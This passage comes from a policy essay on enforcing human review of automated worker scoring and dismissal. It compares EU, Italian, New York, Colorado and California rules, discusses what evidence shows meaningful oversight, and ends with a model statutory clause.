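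Its largest success came under a different set of laws. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over alleged breaches of the city's rules for delivery workers, with $115 million going to more than 260,000 of them. DoorDash must also set up a system that lets workers send trip details directly to the agency's analysts. With records of trips and payments, an analyst can easily detect underpayment by comparing what workers were owed with what they received. Under Local Law 144, the agency gets no comparable figures from an employer that discloses nothing.

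The proposed POWER Act would let individuals, workers and nonprofits sue over unfair or unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Whether a missing bias audit would qualify depends on the final text.

### Who can find a breach

Every enforcement design depends on somebody learning that an employer has done something wrong.

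| Enforcer | What it can do | What it needs to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (GDPR) | Order changes; fine up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A complaint, a press report or its own inspection |
| AI Act authority | Demand documents and logs; fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches by suppliers and employers | A complaint, a supplier's incident report or its own check |
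| Labour inspectorate | Visit workplaces and question staff; other powers vary by country | Access to the software's records and someone who can read them |
| Colorado's attorney general | Enforce the act, with a 60-day period for companies to cure violations | Complaints from people who know that a system was involved |
| California's labour commissioner | Investigate, order temporary relief, issue citations, sue | An employee who received a notice, or suspects she should have |
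| Worker | Claim lost pay or other remedies under dismissal, discrimination or data protection law | A suspicion, and then documents from the employer |
| Union | Seek court orders or damages, where national law allows | Members' accounts, which it can compare |

Italy's cases against Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, show how a regulator can use its own inspection powers to enforce these duties. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million over a system that scored riders and could cut off their access to shifts. Foodinho had not properly explained the system to the riders or given them a way to reach a person and contest the result.

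The second case began in 2022, after a rider died in a road accident in Florence and an automatic message announced that the company had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The authority opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million and again found that riders had no human intervention in automated decisions and no means of contesting them. The two fines came to roughly €140 per affected rider, with about 19,000 riders in the first case and 35,000 in the second. A company may accept fines that small as a cost of business. The orders to change the system could have cost more, but the second finding suggests that the authority did not check soon enough whether the first orders had worked.

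Data protection authorities will also enforce the algorithmic rules of the Platform Work Directive, with the same ceiling on fines, while labour authorities handle matters such as employment status. The two have to cooperate, which makes sense because data protection authorities understand the data and labour authorities know the workplace. A labour inspector walking through the warehouse could find the heavy aisle, which a data specialist might miss by looking only at the scores.

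Workers cannot sue under Colorado's act, so enforcement depends on the attorney general noticing that a company is ignoring requests for review. The 60-day cure period is reasonable for a small employer that has misunderstood a new law and can send a missing notice late, but it lets a company that knows the law do nothing, at less risk, until the attorney general writes. Curing the violation on day 59 also doesn't restore the pay a dismissed worker lost while she waited.

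California lets several parties enforce SB 947 but obliges none of them to act. The bill's digests on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site show that an earlier version would have required the labour commissioner to enforce it, whereas the final one only authorises her to. Prosecutors can seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. National Law Review also expects employees to try the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them claim civil penalties for labour code violations on behalf of themselves and colleagues. If that works, a company that dismissed 200 people without corroboration might owe $500 for each, or $100,000 in total. At the state's minimum wage, $500 is less than a week's pay, but one employee's lawyer could bring the claim without waiting for an official to act.

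Some states let workers enforce these duties more directly. Illinois treats a failure to notify employees about AI as a civil rights violation, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), and people can report such violations to the state's human rights department. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists access to agencies and courts among the main strengths of the newer laws. In a private lawsuit, a judge can also order the company to hand over documents. But a lawsuit is too expensive for most single rejections, and the plaintiff still needs a reason to suspect the software.

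Unions can supply that reason because they hear from many members at once. In Bologna, unions challenged a Deliveroo program that lowered riders' rankings, and so their choice of shifts, when they didn't turn up or cancelled late. On 31 December 2020 the court held that the program discriminated indirectly because it treated a rider on strike like one who hadn't bothered to come. Deliveroo had to pay €50,000. The warehouse score had a similar fault, since it ignored the reason for a slow week. No single rider could easily have shown the pattern, and Italian law let the unions sue in their own name.

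### Turning human control into evidence

Once an enforcer opens a case, the employer will usually say that a person decided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking such a claim. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the reviewer received training and a warning about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers can watch reviewers at work and measure how often they notice bad output and correctly override it.

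The checklist is cheap, but the warehouse manager could pass it and still approve forty names in ten minutes. Testing measures how well the oversight works, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace or remain valid after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear. In their position paper, which presents no data, they warn that employers who are allowed to explain their arrangements afterwards can defend almost any of them as the best possible option. The evidence therefore has to be in place before a dispute arises.

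The simplest evidence of human control is a named reviewer with written authority. If the company's file records that Ms A may reject any recommendation without consulting the person who set the target, a judge can ask her whether that was true in practice. A file that records only that "management reviewed the case" gives the judge nobody to question. Naming the reviewer should identify a witness without making her liable for the company's mistake.

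Enforcement also depends on what the records of each decision contain. The log for the woman's dismissal might show a recommendation at 14:02:11 and an approval by user 118 at 14:02:31. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that such a log cannot show whether a human was able to intervene. It records an action but not whether the person had authority at that moment or enough time to act. To show this, a record must label events in the terms the law uses and connect them to one another. In the warehouse, it would have to identify user 118 as someone entitled to reject the recommendation, list the evidence that user opened and state when the dismissal took effect.

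Janssen writes about AI agents and argues from constructed cases. He has planned an experiment in which expert panels would try to settle the same questions from poorer and richer records, but has reported no results. He acknowledges that a complete record can still be false, and that no record of single events can settle whether a system is fair overall. Protecting a log from alteration also doesn't help if the relevant fact was never recorded.

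Review times are useful mainly for ruling things out. If the log shows that a manager approved a decision after twenty seconds, she can't have phoned the team leader during the review. A review time of twenty minutes proves very little, because she may have left the file open while she had lunch.

Override rates are even weaker evidence on their own. If the program recommends 1,000 dismissals and 50 are mistaken, one manager might reject exactly those 50, while another rejects 50 names at random and catches two or three of the mistakes on average. Both have an override rate of 5%. If 300 of the recommendations were mistaken, a 5% override rate would leave at least 250 mistakes uncorrected. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it can come from a careful manager, a bad program or a manager who protects her friends. To interpret the rate, an enforcer needs an estimate of how often the program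 is wrong.

Planted errors provide one part of that estimate, the share of mistakes a reviewer catches. The employer could make them from old cases in which it later found a mistake, changing the names. The careful manager would catch most of them and the random one about 5%. Small tests are unreliable, though, so a reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% (95% confidence interval). If she catches 32 of 40, the range narrows to about 64% to 91%. With forty real recommendations and two planted ones a week, the warehouse would need twenty weeks to test her on 40 errors, and a firm that dismisses five people a year would never reach that number. Reviewers who know about the tests may also check more carefully than usual, but that benefit lasts only while the tests continue.

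All of these measures monitor the manager, who is a worker too. If the company used her review times to set a target, it would recreate the pressure that made her click. The company should use the records to check the arrangement, not to appraise her, and should give workers' representatives access to them.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when records are missing. Under Local Law 144, a missing audit does not prove a violation, and an outsider has to show that the employer's tool was covered. In the Amsterdam case, Uber had to prove meaningful human intervention and lost when it couldn't. SB 947 also puts the burden on the employer, but only after a worker shows that the employer used a system. Shifting the burden therefore works best when employers must also declare which systems they use. New York could apply the same idea by requiring employers to file either an audit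 or a signed statement that they use no covered tool. An investigator could prove that a statement was false.

### Adopted but not yet in force

No authority can yet fine an employer for breaching the AI Act's duties for employment systems, because the EU postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The official reason is that the standards are not ready, and Langer and colleagues give it some support. They write that without concrete standards, companies cannot know whether they comply, small companies may give up useful systems, and "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

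Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that sixteen more months will solve the problem. How much oversight is enough depends on the setting, and there is no agreed measure of whether a reviewer has understood a system or resisted automation bias. Even with the standards in place, employers may therefore still have to decide how long a reviewer should spend on a dismissal. A duty to keep review records could have started on time without any standard, and the records would have given the people writing the standards some evidence to use.

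Most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the Platform Work Directive into national law. By late November only three had done so, and eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting for the EU to weaken the directive, as it weakened its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. This is an inference about motives, but employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the text. Human Rights Watch argues that every day of delay lets the platforms set the terms of work, and it wants the Commission to start infringement proceedings at once.

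Such proceedings are slow. In 2025, more than three years after the deadline, the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistle-blowers late. Spain had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day over a directive on work-life balance. Neither sum went to workers. Meanwhile, a courier in Berlin cannot sue a private platform under an untransposed directive, because it binds only the state. He could in principle claim damages from Germany, a route the Court opened in 1991, but few people would attempt it over a suspended account.

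Colorado postponed the start of its 2024 act from February 2026 to the end of June, then replaced the act in May before it could be enforced. A federal court order already restricts enforcement of the replacement.

The federal government has also tried to stop state AI laws in general. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's act by name and created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but none for employment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or the courts would have to act.

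The stated reason for federal pre-emption of state law is that companies, especially small ones, cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* lists at least seven new or amended measures in just four states, with different definitions and starting dates. Critics reply that pre-emption would replace these rules with very little. National Law Review described California as legislating "amid federal inaction", and the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2025. Federal discrimination law still covers automated decisions, but it has no general requirement that a person check a dismissal. A single federal standard would answer the companies' complaint without removing workers' protection, as long as Congress wrote it before overriding the states.

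### A model clause

The following text could go into a statute or, with small changes, a collective agreement. It covers current employees. Recruitment needs a published audit and a signed declaration instead of hearings, because a hearing for each of 30,000 applicants is impractical and bias in hiring can be detected only by comparing many applications.

A model clause can make these duties enforceable by voiding any measure for which the employer cannot produce a record of human review, and by allowing the worker, her union and the labour inspectorate each to enforce it. The employer also owes the worker any pay she lost. The clause applies whenever software has scored, ranked or flagged a worker and the employer then considers disciplining or dismissing her or reducing her pay or hours. The case is decided by a reviewer whom the employer has named in writing, who did not set the target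 concerned and who may reject the software's output without anyone's consent. Before deciding, the reviewer hears the worker and examines evidence that comes from neither the software nor its data. No measure takes effect before the decision, but if someone is in danger, the employer may suspend the worker on full pay for up to ten working days. The reviewer records at the time what she examined, whom she asked and why she accepted or rejected the output. The employer keeps the record for three years and gives the worker a copy with the decision. It may not penalise a reviewer for rejecting an output or for overlooking evidence that it did not give her. Twice a year the employer tests its reviewers on cases with known errors and gives workers' representatives the results, the override rates and the review times. Every January it files a signed list of the software it uses for these purposes,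 or a signed statement that it uses none.

| Part | Evasion it blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Calling the score a minor factor, or arithmetic that isn't AI |
| 2 | Giving the task to a junior employee who cannot refuse, or to the person who set the target |
| 3 | Checking the score only against the pick counts that produced it |
| 4 | Withdrawing a worker's shifts while her file waits for review |
| 5 | Composing the reasons after the worker sues |
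| 6 | Training reviewers on paper when they notice nothing in practice |
| 7 | Marking managers down for overrides, or blaming them for the company's gaps |
| 8 | Losing the log, or never keeping one |
| 9 | Staying silent, or relying on a regulator that has no time |

Parts 2 and 6 would burden small firms most. A firm with a single manager could borrow a reviewer from another firm or an employers' association, and one with too few cases for a meaningful test could be exempt from part 6. An employer could avoid the whole clause by deleting the score and letting managers choose names from the raw counts. The woman in the heavy aisle would then depend on ordinary dismissal law, which in much of the United States would not require her employer to give a reason.
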